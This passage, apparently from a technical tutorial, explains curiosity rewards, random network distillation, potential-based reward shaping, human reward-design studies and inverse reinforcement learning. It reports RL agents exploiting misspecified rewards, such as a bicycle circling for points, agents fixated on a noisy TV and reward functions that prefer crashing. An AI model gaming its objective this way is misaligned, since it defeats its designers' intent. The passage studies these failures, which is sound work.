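The hundredth visit to a place gives a reward of 0.01 under the first formula and 0.1 under the second. A hundred visits to the same place give a total of about 5.2 and 18.6 respectively, while one visit each to a hundred new places gives 100 under either formula.

Counting works well on a small grid but not with camera images. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) point out in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* that a learner using such images will visit most states at most once. Two photographs of the same street corner differ in some pixel, so both count as new. A pseudo-count avoids this problem by using a statistical model of past images to estimate how familiar a new one is. Prediction error can also replace the count, since networks usually make smaller errors on inputs that resemble their training data.

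### Surprise in learned features

Predicting every pixel of the next image is hard, and much of the effort is wasted. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) give the example of leaves moving in a breeze. No practical model can predict where each leaf will be, so a learner rewarded for errors in its pixel predictions could watch a tree indefinitely. The researchers divide what the learner sees into things it can control, things it can't control but that can affect it (such as another driver's car), and things it can't control and that don't affect it (such as the leaves). They wanted a measure of surprise that excludes the last group.

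Their intrinsic curiosity module has three parts:

1. An encoder turns each observation $s_t$ into a short list of numbers, the features $\phi(s_t)$.
2. An inverse model looks at the features before and after an action, $\phi(s_t)$ and $\phi(s_{t+1})$, and guesses which action $a_t$ the learner took. The encoder trains together with this model so that the guesses improve.
3. A forward model takes $\phi(s_t)$ and $a_t$ and predicts the next features. Its prediction is $\hat\phi(s_{t+1})$.

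The reward is the forward model's error, multiplied by a constant $\eta$ that sets its size:

$$r_t=\frac{\eta}{2}\left\|\hat\phi(s_{t+1})-\phi(s_{t+1})\right\|^2.$$

The second step filters out the leaves. Suppose a network has to infer from two successive camera images whether a cyclist turned left or right. The shift of the road between the images helps, but the movement of the leaves doesn't depend on the turn. Training therefore doesn't push the encoder to record the leaves, so errors in predicting them don't count towards the reward. The task also stops the encoder from giving every image the same features. It could do that if the only aim were to make the features predictable, and there would then never be any surprise.

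But the filter can remove too much. A car approaching from a side street also looks much the same whichever way the cyclist turned, so the features may leave it out, even though it belongs to the second group and could kill the cyclist.

Pathak and colleagues tested the curiosity module in VizDoom, a research version of the shooting game Doom. The learner had to find a vest in a map of nine rooms and got a reward of 1 only for reaching it. Starting 270 steps away by the best route, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm never learned to find the vest, while the same algorithm with the module learned to find it every time. From 350 steps away, the algorithm with the module succeeded in 66% of runs, though there were only three runs of each method. Replacing the curiosity reward with random numbers didn't work at all, so the benefit didn't come from noise in the reward.

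They then replaced 40% of the image with white noise. The full module still solved the 270-step task perfectly, but a version that predicted pixels did much worse than before. The noise had nothing to do with the learner's actions, so it was the kind of distraction the filter was designed to remove.

*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* reports that a learner with no reward from the game got through more than 30% of the first level of Super Mario Bros. It also learned to kill and dodge enemies, possibly because dying early kept it from seeing anything new. Skills learned this way can disappear. The policy from the first level covered an average distance of 319 on the third level without further training. After more training there on curiosity alone, the average fell to 98. Pathak and colleagues explain that the learner couldn't get past a difficult point and already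 knew everything before it, so it had almost no reward left to learn from and its policy slowly got worse.

### 54 environments without a score

Pathak then joined researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere to test how much machines could learn from curiosity alone. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained learners in 54 environments without rewarding them for the task. The environments were 48 Atari video games, Super Mario Bros., a juggling task, a four-legged walker, a version of Pong with a curious learner on each side, and two mazes. The researchers used the game scores only for evaluation.

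They also hid the end of each game from the learner. In some games, such as Breakout, a player can get a high score just by staying alive, so a signal that marks death reveals much of the task. Without that signal, losing the last life just returns the learner to the start of the game. The learner still tended to avoid this, because it had seen the start many times and could predict it well.

The reward was again the error in predicting the features of the next observation. (Squared error is equivalent to the surprise $-\log p$, up to constants, if the model's uncertainty is a bell curve of fixed width.) The researchers compared several kinds of features. Raw pixels did badly everywhere. Agents using features from an encoder trained to guess the action, as in the curiosity module, outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games. Agents using features from a network with fixed random weights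 did so in 70%. (A caption in the paper's appendix gives 71% and 67%, for most of the training period.) Random features may do well because they don't change during training, which gives the forward model a fixed target. But the trained features seemed to transfer better to new levels of Mario.

The learners sometimes did far more than beat random play. In Mario, a version trained on 2,048 copies of the game at once discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks. The pattern of remaining bricks gets more complicated as the game goes on, so hitting more bricks brings more surprise as well as more points.

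Burda and colleagues suggest that this is partly because game designers are good at leading players from one new thing to the next. Players who do well see new levels, and players who fail usually go back to a familiar beginning, so looking for novelty is a good way to score points in many games. The explanation fits the results, but the study didn't test it in environments that weren't designed to interest people. A bicycle that crashes on a real road doesn't go back to a familiar starting point, and each crash may look different from the last.

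Even in the games, seeking surprise sometimes failed to raise the score. In ordinary Pong, the learner's games kept getting longer while its score levelled off, because it was keeping the ball in play instead of winning points. When curious learners controlled both paddles, the rallies became so long that they broke the game's emulator. In a few games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, a curious learner could do worse than random play. These learners were doing well at their specified objective, which was to seek surprise and did not include the score.

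### A television in the maze

None of these games showed the noisy-TV problem clearly, so Burda and colleagues built a maze to produce it. The maze had nine rooms, with the learner starting in the first and a reward of 1 in the ninth. The learner never found the goal when it had only that reward to learn from, but with curiosity added, it usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the learner an extra action that changed the channel at random.

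The television drastically slowed learning with both random features and features trained to guess the action, but in some runs the learner eventually reached the goal consistently. This is consistent with the coin calculation, since the learner could also earn a task reward, and how strongly the television attracted it depended on the other rewards available.

The filter that had removed the white noise in VizDoom couldn't be relied on here because the learner controlled the television. A change of channel is good evidence that the learner has just pressed the button, so an encoder trained to guess actions has a reason to keep the picture in its features. But nothing in the features can predict which channel will come next. Even with a perfect model, the average surprise per press is the entropy of the channel choice,

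$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of channel $i$. For a fair coin this gives one bit.

A curious learner can also get stuck on outcomes that aren't truly random. *Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning* (Savinov and Lillicrap, 2018) describes a learner that had the curiosity module and was supposed to find an item in a maze. It also had a laser-like gadget, and it spent its time marking the walls with it instead of searching. The marks followed the simulator's rules, but they were too hard for the model to predict, so they remained surprising.

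Rewarding improvement would solve this in principle, as Schmidhuber had argued in 1991. But Pathak and colleagues knew of no computationally feasible way to measure learning progress for learners like theirs. Oudeyer's robots had measured it using only a few sensor readings and small, separate regions. Learners that train on images from many copies of a game at once need a reward that takes little computation.

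### Random network distillation

In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda and colleagues kept prediction error as the reward but changed what the network has to predict. They start with a network $f$ whose weights are random and never change. It turns each observation $x$ into a list of numbers that have no particular meaning. A second network, $\hat f$, trains on the observations that the learner encounters and tries to produce the same numbers. The reward is its error,

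$$r(x)=\left\|\hat f(x)-f(x)\right\|^2.$$

The error is small in a familiar room, where $\hat f$ has been trained on many observations, and usually larger in a new one. The method therefore works somewhat like a visit count, except that seeing one observation also makes similar ones more familiar. Each reward takes little computation.

It also removes the reward for watching an unpredictable coin. A network that predicts the next image can't reliably predict whether the coin will show heads or tails. In this method, the second network receives the image after the coin has landed, and $f$ always gives the same output for the same image. Once the learner has seen both sides often enough, neither brings much reward. Burda and colleagues list four causes of prediction error: too little experience of similar situations, randomness, a model that is too simple or lacks information, and training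 that fails to find the best predictor. Only the first indicates novelty. Their method avoids the second and third causes because $f$ is deterministic and the second network can represent it.

If the second network copied $f$ perfectly, its error would be zero even on observations the learner had never seen, which would end exploration. To check whether this happens in practice, the researchers trained the second network on images of handwritten digits, mostly zeros plus a varying number of images of another digit. Its error on new images of the other digit fell as the number of training examples of that digit grew, so the error tracked familiarity.

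They also let curiosity rewards carry over from one game to the next, since something learned in one game is no longer new in the next, but stopped counting rewards from the game's score when the game ended. If score rewards had carried over too, a policy could have learned to pick up an easy reward near the start, lose and repeat.

### Montezuma's Revenge

Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari game in which the player collects keys and treasure while avoiding skulls, lasers and other dangers. Rewards can be hundreds of steps apart even with the best play, and a learner that acts at random leaves the first room only once every few million steps. In 2016, a method with pseudo-counts reached 15 of the 24 rooms in the first level, and later methods similar to it did no better.

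The best learner with random network distillation often found 22 of the 24 rooms. One run visited all 24 and once completed the level, with a score of 17,500. Without any reward from the game, the method still consistently found more than half the rooms, and one run found 21. Earlier learners had matched or beaten human experts by training on demonstrations, but Burda and colleagues believed theirs was the first to beat the average human score without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state.

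They compared average scores on six Atari games where rewards are rare:

| Game | Random network distillation | Surprise at the next observation | No curiosity | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 400 | 2,497 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 1,712 | 0 | 1,188 |
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,371 | 3,426 | 3,351 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 33 | 105 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,246 | 3,387 | 12,327 |
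| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, a learner rewarded for surprise at the next observation did worse than one with no curiosity, and ended up going back and forth between two rooms. The researchers had set the game to repeat the player's previous action at random, a common testing procedure that stops a learner from succeeding by memorising a fixed sequence of moves. At the edge of a room, this made it impossible to know whether one more step would lead into the next room, so the learner could earn the reward for surprise there again and again.

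Random network distillation avoided the doorway, but it didn't solve planning far ahead. The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has four keys and six doors, and each key works only once. To finish the level, the player has to save two keys for the last two doors, which means giving up the immediate rewards for opening easier ones. The novelty reward for saving the keys was too small to make up for this loss, and the learner rarely stumbled on the right strategy.

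## Extra rewards for progress, from 1994

A designer who knows that the last doors in Montezuma's Revenge need keys can give the learner extra points for saving keys. This idea comes from the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who found that he had to reward any movement towards a lever to train a rat to push it, as Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015) recount in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*. Skinner called the procedure shaping. As Lumen Learning's *Reinforcement* describes it, the trainer first rewards anything that resembles the target behaviour, then only closer and closer approximations, and finally only the behaviour itself. Skinner used shaping to teach pigeons to walk in figures of eight and to play ping pong.

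Robot researchers began using shaping in the 1990s. In 1994 Maja Matarić interpreted it as designing a more complex reward function, and Marco Dorigo and Marco Colombetti later used it on a real robot to turn an expert's instructions into rewards. But a fixed reward function keeps rewarding the early steps indefinitely, whereas Skinner's trainer stops once the animal has moved past them.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

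Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their explanation that the reward function rewarded circling.

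A circle takes the bicycle closer to the goal on one side and further away on the other. In the smallest version, each lap has one step closer, which earns 1 point, and one step away, which earns 0. Every lap therefore pays 1 point. With a discount factor of 0.99, circling for ever is worth

$$1+0.99^2+0.99^4+\dots=\frac{1}{1-0.99^2}\approx 50.$$

If the goal is 20 steps away and arrival earns one more point, riding straight there is worth only about 19 points. Circling is the best policy under this reward, so a better learning algorithm would only have found it sooner.

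Harutyunyan and colleagues reproduced the problem on a 20-by-20 grid, with the goal in the bottom right corner and an extra reward for every move right or down. The learner took longer and longer to reach the goal as training went on, because it had learned to go back and collect the same rewards again. A boat-racing agent later learned a similar loop.

### Shaping rewards that cancel out

The obvious repair is to charge for moving away. This nearly works, but the discount makes the later charge slightly smaller than the earlier reward. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form that cancels exactly. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and the extra reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

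$$F(s,s')=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

In the small loop, suppose the far point has potential 0 and the near point has potential 1:

| Extra reward | Step closer | Step away | Discounted total for one lap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for progress only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Equal reward and charge | 1 | −1 | 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 |
| Potential-based | 0.99 | −1 | 0.99 − 0.99 = 0 |

The same cancellation happens on every route. If a ride visits the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$, its return with the extra rewards is

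$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\big[r_t+\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t r_t+\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0).$$

The first step adds $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ and the second subtracts it. Later terms cancel in the same way, leaving only the first and last. The policy doesn't affect the starting state, so $\Phi(s_0)$ is the same for every policy. In a task that never ends, the last term shrinks to zero if $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. Every policy's expected return then changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

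*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) develops the comparison with physics that gave the potential its name. The energy a cyclist needs to overcome gravity between two places depends only on their heights, so the total for any round trip is zero.

For rides that do end, the term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ can cause problems because the policy affects where they end. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two possible endings. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a state with potential 0, the last step gives a shaped reward of $1000\gamma$ for the first ending and $100+10\gamma$ for the second, so the learner prefers the ending with no reward whenever $\gamma$ is above about 0.1. Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, even if it stops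 only because time has run out, fixes this. The last step then cancels whatever the learner has gained from the potential along the way.

Ng and colleagues also proved that unless the designer knows more about the environment, any change to the rewards that doesn't take this form may make a worse policy optimal, apart from multiplying them all by a positive number. To see why, suppose the original reward is zero everywhere, so that all policies are equally good. If an extra reward isn't potential-based, two endless rides from the same starting point can earn different totals. In a world where both rides are possible, the extra reward then makes one better than the other.

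Jenner and colleagues strengthened this result by showing that, under certain conditions, the form is still necessary when the designer knows that some moves are impossible, such as jumping across a grid. But a designer who knows the full task has more freedom. For example, a bonus of 0.1 for turning left at a junction does no harm if the rider passes it only once and turning right is worth 5 points more. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises all the reward changes that preserve a given task's optimal policies.

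### A potential as a first guess

Potential-based shaping turns out to be the same thing as starting the learner with a guess. Many algorithms keep a table of Q-values, where $Q(s,a)$ estimates the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well afterwards. After each step, the algorithm corrects the estimate by a fraction of its error. With shaping, this error is

$$r+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a).$$

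*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares this learner with one that gets no shaping rewards but starts with $\Phi(s)$ added to every Q-value. Replacing $Q(s,a)$ with $Q(s,a)+\Phi(s)$ in the ordinary error formula gives the expression above, so the two learners make the same corrections from the same experience. They also choose actions with the same probabilities under the usual selection rules, because $\Phi(s)$ raises the Q-values of all actions in a state equally.

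The best possible guess is the optimal value function, $\Phi=V^*$. In a predictable environment, the reward plus the bonus is then 0 for every optimal action and negative for every other action, so the learner needs to look only one step ahead. But a designer who knew $V^*$ would already have solved the task.

In their own tests, which Klassen's slides describe, Ng and colleagues used rough estimates instead. On one grid, each step lost the learner 1 point and a move went in the intended direction at least 80% of the time. They divided the distance to the goal by 0.8 to estimate how many steps remained, and used the negative of that number as the potential. On another grid, the learner had to collect four flags in order, and they based the potential partly on how many it already had.

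A bad guess can make learning very slow. Wiewiora warns that if the initial values are too low, the time needed to find the goal even once can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions.

### What the theorem leaves open

Potential-based shaping doesn't change which policy is optimal under the designer's original reward, even if that reward is wrong. A machine that earns a point for every turn of its rear wheel will still do best by propping itself against a fence and spinning the wheel, whatever potential the designer adds.

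The theorem also doesn't determine which policy a learner will have when training stops. In Müller and Kudenko (2025), *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, a learner had to cross a 25 by 25 grid with $V^*$ as the potential. It learned quickly when all its Q-values started at 0 or at 0.01, but when they all started at 1 or at −1, it still hadn't settled on a good route after 100,000 steps.

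Müller and Kudenko's remedy is to shift the potential of every non-terminal state by the same constant, which they call a bias. This doesn't change the order of the states or the optimal policy, but it does change the reward for each step. With $\gamma=0.95$, subtracting 20 from every potential adds 1 point per step, since $0.95\times(-20)-(-20)=1$. The right constant cancels the mismatch between the ordinary reward per step and the initial Q-values, so that steps to a better state look better than expected and other steps look worse. With a single reward of 1 point at the goal, only that constant led to the best route within 250,000 steps.

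The results were less reliable when the learner lost 1 point per step. With the right shift, some learners learned very quickly and others failed completely. The potential has to return to zero at the end of an episode, so subtracting 20 everywhere else also adds 20 points to the last step, wherever it happens. Some learners kept going back to a place where the time limit had once cut an episode short. Going to the goal was still the optimal policy, and the learners would have found it with unlimited training.

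In the mountain car task, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, and it loses 1 point per step. A neural network learned the best policies for this task with a shift worth 1 point per step. In a pole-balancing task, any positive shift kept the score close to zero.

A discount can also make the shaping reward for progress negative. Suppose a bicycle's potential is the number of metres it has covered, and $\gamma$ is 0.99. At 500 metres, riding one metre further earns $0.99\times501-500=-4.01$. Standing still earns −5 and rolling back a metre earns −5.99, so going forward is still the best choice. But until the learner has tried the alternatives, it has only the negative reward for progress to learn from.

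### Why engineers often use other rewards

Most of the successful reinforcement learning in robotics has used simpler shaping terms without the guarantee. These terms typically reward a robot at every moment for being in a good position, such as standing upright, rather than for improving its position. Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, compared the two approaches on a simulated humanoid robot that had to run and turn at commanded speeds. They started with a basic reward for following the commands smoothly, then added terms for an upright torso, a body height of 60 centimetres and well-aligned legs, either directly or as potentials. They trained each version ten times.

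Potential-based shaping was only slightly faster than the alternatives, but the engineers didn't have to choose the weights of the terms so carefully. When they varied each weight from a tenth to ten times its usual value, performance on the basic reward changed far less with potentials than with direct terms. A large direct reward for staying upright was especially harmful, because a running body naturally sways and leans into turns. The direct height reward also held the robot at an average of 59.6 centimetres, almost exactly the height the engineers had picked by hand, while the robot with potentials ran at 63.9.

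Without shaping, the robot learned to run with its legs turned inward and often fell in fast turns. Jeon and colleagues suggest this gait had helped it stay upright early in training. Both kinds of shaping corrected the gait. Potential-based shaping therefore improved the policy that training reached, which the theorem doesn't guarantee.

Jeon and colleagues had to give up the guarantee to get these results. The discount in the shaping formula made training unstable, so they set that discount to 1 but kept it at 0.99 for the task itself. As a result, the extra rewards no longer cancel exactly, as in the second row of the table above.

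Some advice is also hard to express as a potential. Harutyunyan and colleagues consider an expert who wants to encourage one action in one state. The natural choice, a potential of 1 for that action and 0 for everything else, discourages the action, because taking it moves the learner from 1 to 0 and subtracts a point from its reward. A direct reward for the action is much easier to write and isn't always harmful. In a pole-balancing task, direct rewards for pushing the cart towards the side where the pole was leaning did less damage than the direct rewards had done on the grid.

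### How people design rewards

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examined the rewards in 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. At least 13 included shaping, such as rewards for staying near the centre of the lane, passing other vehicles or steering straight at all times. A penalty for changing lanes, another form of shaping, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Of the 10 publications the paper examined in detail, eight used shaping, and none of those eight separated it from the true reward or discussed whether it preserved the optimal policy.

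They also asked whether each reward function would rank leaving the car parked above crashing halfway through a drive. They could work this out for nine of the ten, and seven of those ranked the crash higher. This can easily happen when a car earns points along the way. Suppose a full route earns 100 points, spread evenly, and a crash loses 40. Crashing halfway then scores 10, and staying parked scores 0.

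Raising the penalty to 100 would reverse this order but still allow very dangerous driving. A crash halfway would now score −50. If the car completes a fraction $p$ of its trips and crashes halfway on the others, its average score is $100p-50(1-p)$, which is better than staying parked whenever $p$ is above one third. Knox and colleagues calculated the same break-even point for the nine published reward functions. None of them required safer driving than the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. Even the most cautious one would approve of a car that crashed 2,000 times as often. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.)

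Knox and colleagues accept that a realistic penalty can teach a beginner never to move, but they suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. This resembles Skinner's procedure, in which the early rewards are temporary.

The designers of eight of these reward functions told Knox and colleagues that they had used trial and error, adjusting the reward until the car drove acceptably. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experts for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* and found that 92% had designed their latest reward function this way. They then watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, design rewards for a simple task.

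The task takes place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. A simulated creature should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible without hunger, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it becomes thirsty at random. Participants had an hour to choose an algorithm, its settings and the rewards for four states: hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, or neither. Of the participants, 97% added shaping, although they could have given 1 point for every step without hunger, and any of the available algorithms could have learned from that.

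The final reward functions of 53% of participants failed to encode the task: in at least one layout of the grid, the best policy under their rewards did worse than the best policy for the real task. Most of these functions worked when food and water were in neighbouring corners but failed when they were in opposite corners. One participant chose −1 for hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for only hungry, −0.35 for only thirsty and 1 for neither. These values rank the four situations sensibly, but the best policy under them is to stay at the water and drink forever. The creature never eats and collects 0.3 points at each step, much as the bicycle collected points by circling.

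Booth and colleagues trace such mistakes to how people think about rewards. In their comments during the session, 83% of participants judged how good each situation was in itself, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time.

Designers who choose a reward function by trial and error can also fit it too closely to one algorithm. Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 reward functions for one task with a simple learning algorithm and ranked them by how long the creature went without hunger. The ranking with a discount factor of 0.99 barely correlated with the ranking at 0.8 (0.07, where 1 means identical order). One function produced about 7 times as many hunger-free steps at 0.8 as at 0.99.

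They report that 15 of 22 participants overfitted their rewards in this sense, but the criterion was easy to meet. It counted anyone who had tried and rejected a reward function that did much better than their final choice when used with at least one of three standard algorithms, even if the participant had used a different algorithm. The study also covers only one toy task, in which the true goal was easy to write down. With a real car, the designers would first have to agree on what counts as good driving.

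Booth and colleagues see their results as support for a method called inverse reward design, which tries to infer what a person really wants by treating the reward function they wrote as evidence.

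## Inferring the goal behind behaviour, from 1998

Inverse reinforcement learning is older than inverse reward design, and it starts from someone's behaviour instead of a reward function they wrote. In 1998 the computer scientist Stuart Russell asked whether a program could watch an agent act and work out the reward function behind its behaviour. Other fields had already studied similar questions. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) traces the problem back to Rudolf Kálmán's 1964 work on what control engineers call inverse optimal control.

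Inferring the goal is useful partly because the goal can still apply when the copied actions don't. Suppose a machine has learned to turn left at a bridge by copying a cyclist, and the city then closes the road on the left. The demonstrations don't cover this, but a machine that has learned how much the cyclist dislikes distance and traffic can plan another route. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out that even a slight change in the outcomes of actions can make a learned policy unusable, while the reward function stays valid and may only need extending to new states. Unlike cloning, this planning requires either a model of the environment or practice in it.

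The other reason is that reward functions are hard to write. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list some of the things a driver trades off on a highway: a safe following distance, the kerb, pedestrians, speed, and a slight preference for the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but didn't believe they could assign exact weights to these factors.

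### A reward of zero explains everything

Andrew Ng and Russell gave the problem a precise form in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. A program gets a Markov decision process with the reward function missing, together with the expert's policy or some recordings of it. It has to find a reward function that makes this behaviour optimal. For a known policy $\pi$ and a finite number of states, lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the condition as

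$$(P_a-P_\pi)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R\le 0 \quad\text{for every action } a.$$

$R$ lists the reward of each state. $P_\pi$ is the table of probabilities of moving between states under the expert's policy, $P_a$ is the same table for always taking action $a$, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The product $(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ is the value of each state under the expert's policy. The inequality therefore requires that no action leads, on average, to more valuable states than the expert's choice.

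Suppose a rider leaves home and can turn left to a bakery or right to a park. The rider goes to the bakery and stays there. The condition reduces to $R(\text{bakery})\ge R(\text{park})$. Rewards of 1 for the bakery and 0 for the park satisfy it, but so do −5 and −100. A reward of zero everywhere also fits, but it would fit any behaviour, including going to the park, so we can't learn the rider's goal from it.

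Ng and Russell's remedy was to prefer reward functions that make the expert's policy look much better than the alternatives. Linear programming can maximise this gap efficiently, but the rewards need a cap, since multiplying them all by ten would otherwise always widen it. With rewards between −1 and 1, the bakery gets 1 and the park gets −1. This rules out a reward of zero everywhere, but the rider may have only just preferred the bakery, and the behaviour doesn't support such an extreme difference. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* notes that even perfect information about optimal behaviour doesn't determine the reward function, as Russell had already observed in 1998.

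### Matching feature counts

Abbeel and Ng found a way to perform as well as the expert without knowing the expert's reward function. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state,

$$R(s)=w\cdot\phi(s),$$

where $\phi(s)$ is a list of $k$ numbers between 0 and 1, such as whether the car is in the right lane or has just hit something. The weights $w$ are unknown, but their absolute values add up to at most 1. The expected return of a policy is then

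$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, w\cdot\phi(s_t)\Big]=w\cdot\mu(\pi), \qquad \mu(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\phi(s_t)\Big].$$

The vector $\mu(\pi)$ contains the expected discounted total of each feature. Nobody needs the weights to estimate it, because a program can simply add up the features in the recordings. If a learner's totals are within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the expert's totals $\mu_E$, then for any permitted weights

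$$|w\cdot\mu(\pi)-w\cdot\mu_E|\le\|w\|_2\,\|\mu(\pi)-\mu_E\|_2\le\varepsilon.$$

Suppose a rider's discounted totals are 10 for time on cycle lanes and 2 for time on pavements, and a machine's are 9.9 and 2.1. If the true weights are 0.5 and −0.5, the rider scores 4 and the machine 3.9. If only cycle lanes matter, the rider scores 10 and the machine 9.9. The distance between the two pairs of totals is about 0.14, so the machine can't score more than 0.14 below the rider under any permitted weights.

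The algorithm that finds such a policy has six steps:

1. Pick any policy and estimate its feature totals.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. If this margin is at most $\varepsilon$, stop.
4. Use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for these weights.
5. Estimate the new policy's feature totals.
6. Go back to step 2.

If the first policy spends too long on pavements, step 2 will give pavements a negative weight and step 4 will produce a policy that avoids them. If that policy avoids them too much, the next round of weights will correct for this. When the algorithm stops, the designer can inspect the policies and choose one, or the machine can pick one at random at the start of each ride, with probabilities that bring its average totals close to the expert's.

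Abbeel and Ng prove that the number of rounds grows only slightly faster than the number of features. The number of demonstrations that guarantees success with probability at least $1-\delta$ is

$$m\ge\frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\log\frac{2k}{\delta}.$$

The bound doesn't depend on the number of states, so a huge road network needs no more demonstrations than a small one if the features are the same. However, it is very conservative. With 10 features, $\gamma=0.9$, a tolerance of a tenth of the largest possible return and 95% confidence, it requires about 12,000 demonstrations.

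In practice the algorithm needed far fewer demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng tested it on a grid of 128 by 128 squares, divided into 64 regions with one feature each. Most regions had no reward, and 30% of moves failed and went in a random direction. The algorithm came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations. A program that copied the expert's action in familiar squares and moved at random elsewhere needed many times more. The comparison somewhat favours inferring the reward, because the algorithm also had an exact model of how the grid worked.

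They then drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, some deliberately terrible. The car travelled at 56 miles per hour, faster than the other traffic, so it sometimes had to leave the road to avoid a crash. The algorithm reproduced every style recognisably. In the "nasty" style, the driver hit as many cars as possible. That driver was in collision 11.7% of the time and the learned policy 13.3%, and the learned weight on collisions was positive. For the "nice" driver the weight was negative, and the learned policy almost never crashed.

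The guarantee covers only the features on the list. The simulator had 15, five for the car's position across the road and ten for the distance to the nearest car in its lane. If a driver had also slowed for pedestrians, a policy could have matched all 15 totals and still run them over. Abbeel and Ng prove that a small error in the assumed form of the reward causes only a small loss, but leaving out pedestrians would not be a small error.

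### Helicopters

Abbeel and Ng also worked on radio-controlled helicopters, which are hard to fly and whose stunts are hard to describe in numbers. For *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight* (Abbeel, Coates and colleagues, 2006), a pilot first flew the helicopter to help the researchers find a model of its dynamics and a reward function. Reinforcement learning then produced the controller. The helicopter completed four manoeuvres that no autonomous helicopter had completed before: a forward flip, a sideways roll, and two kinds of funnel, one with the tail pointing inward and one with the nose.

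By 2010 the helicopter could fly loops, land without engine power and perform complete airshows, moving from one stunt to the next by itself. It could also perform "chaos", which many pilots consider the hardest manoeuvre, without having seen it demonstrated. Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010) report that the expert had demonstrated only flips on the spot. This is the kind of result one would hope for from a system that learns a task instead of a list of actions. But the pilots' flights supplied both the dynamics model and the description of the task, so the success doesn't show how much each contributed.

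### Maximum entropy

Feature matching still leaves a choice between policies. If a commuter's rides average 5 kilometres, a machine can match that average by always riding 5, or by riding 4 on half the days and 6 on the others. Another problem is that a person who sometimes takes a poor route isn't optimal for any interesting reward function, so an algorithm that assumes optimality has trouble explaining the behaviour.

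Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, solved both problems by working with probabilities of whole routes. Among all the probability distributions that match the expert's average features, they choose the one with the highest entropy, $-\sum_\zeta P(\zeta)\log P(\zeta)$, where $\zeta$ is a route. This is the least committed distribution that fits, since it adds no preference that the features don't require. If each action has a predictable result, the solution is

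$$P(\zeta\mid\theta)=\frac{e^{\theta\cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad Z(\theta)=\sum_{\zeta'}e^{\theta\cdot f_{\zeta'}}.$$

Here $f_\zeta$ lists the route's feature totals, $\theta$ contains the reward weights, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The reward of a route is $\theta\cdot f_\zeta$. Two routes with equal rewards are equally likely, and one extra point of reward makes a route $e\approx2.7$ times as likely. The formula models people as usually choosing good routes and sometimes choosing worse ones.

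Learning means finding the weights that make the recorded routes most probable. The logarithm of a route's probability is $\theta\cdot f_\zeta-\log Z(\theta)$, and the derivative of $\log Z$ is the average of the features under the model. For the average log probability of the recorded routes, the gradient is therefore

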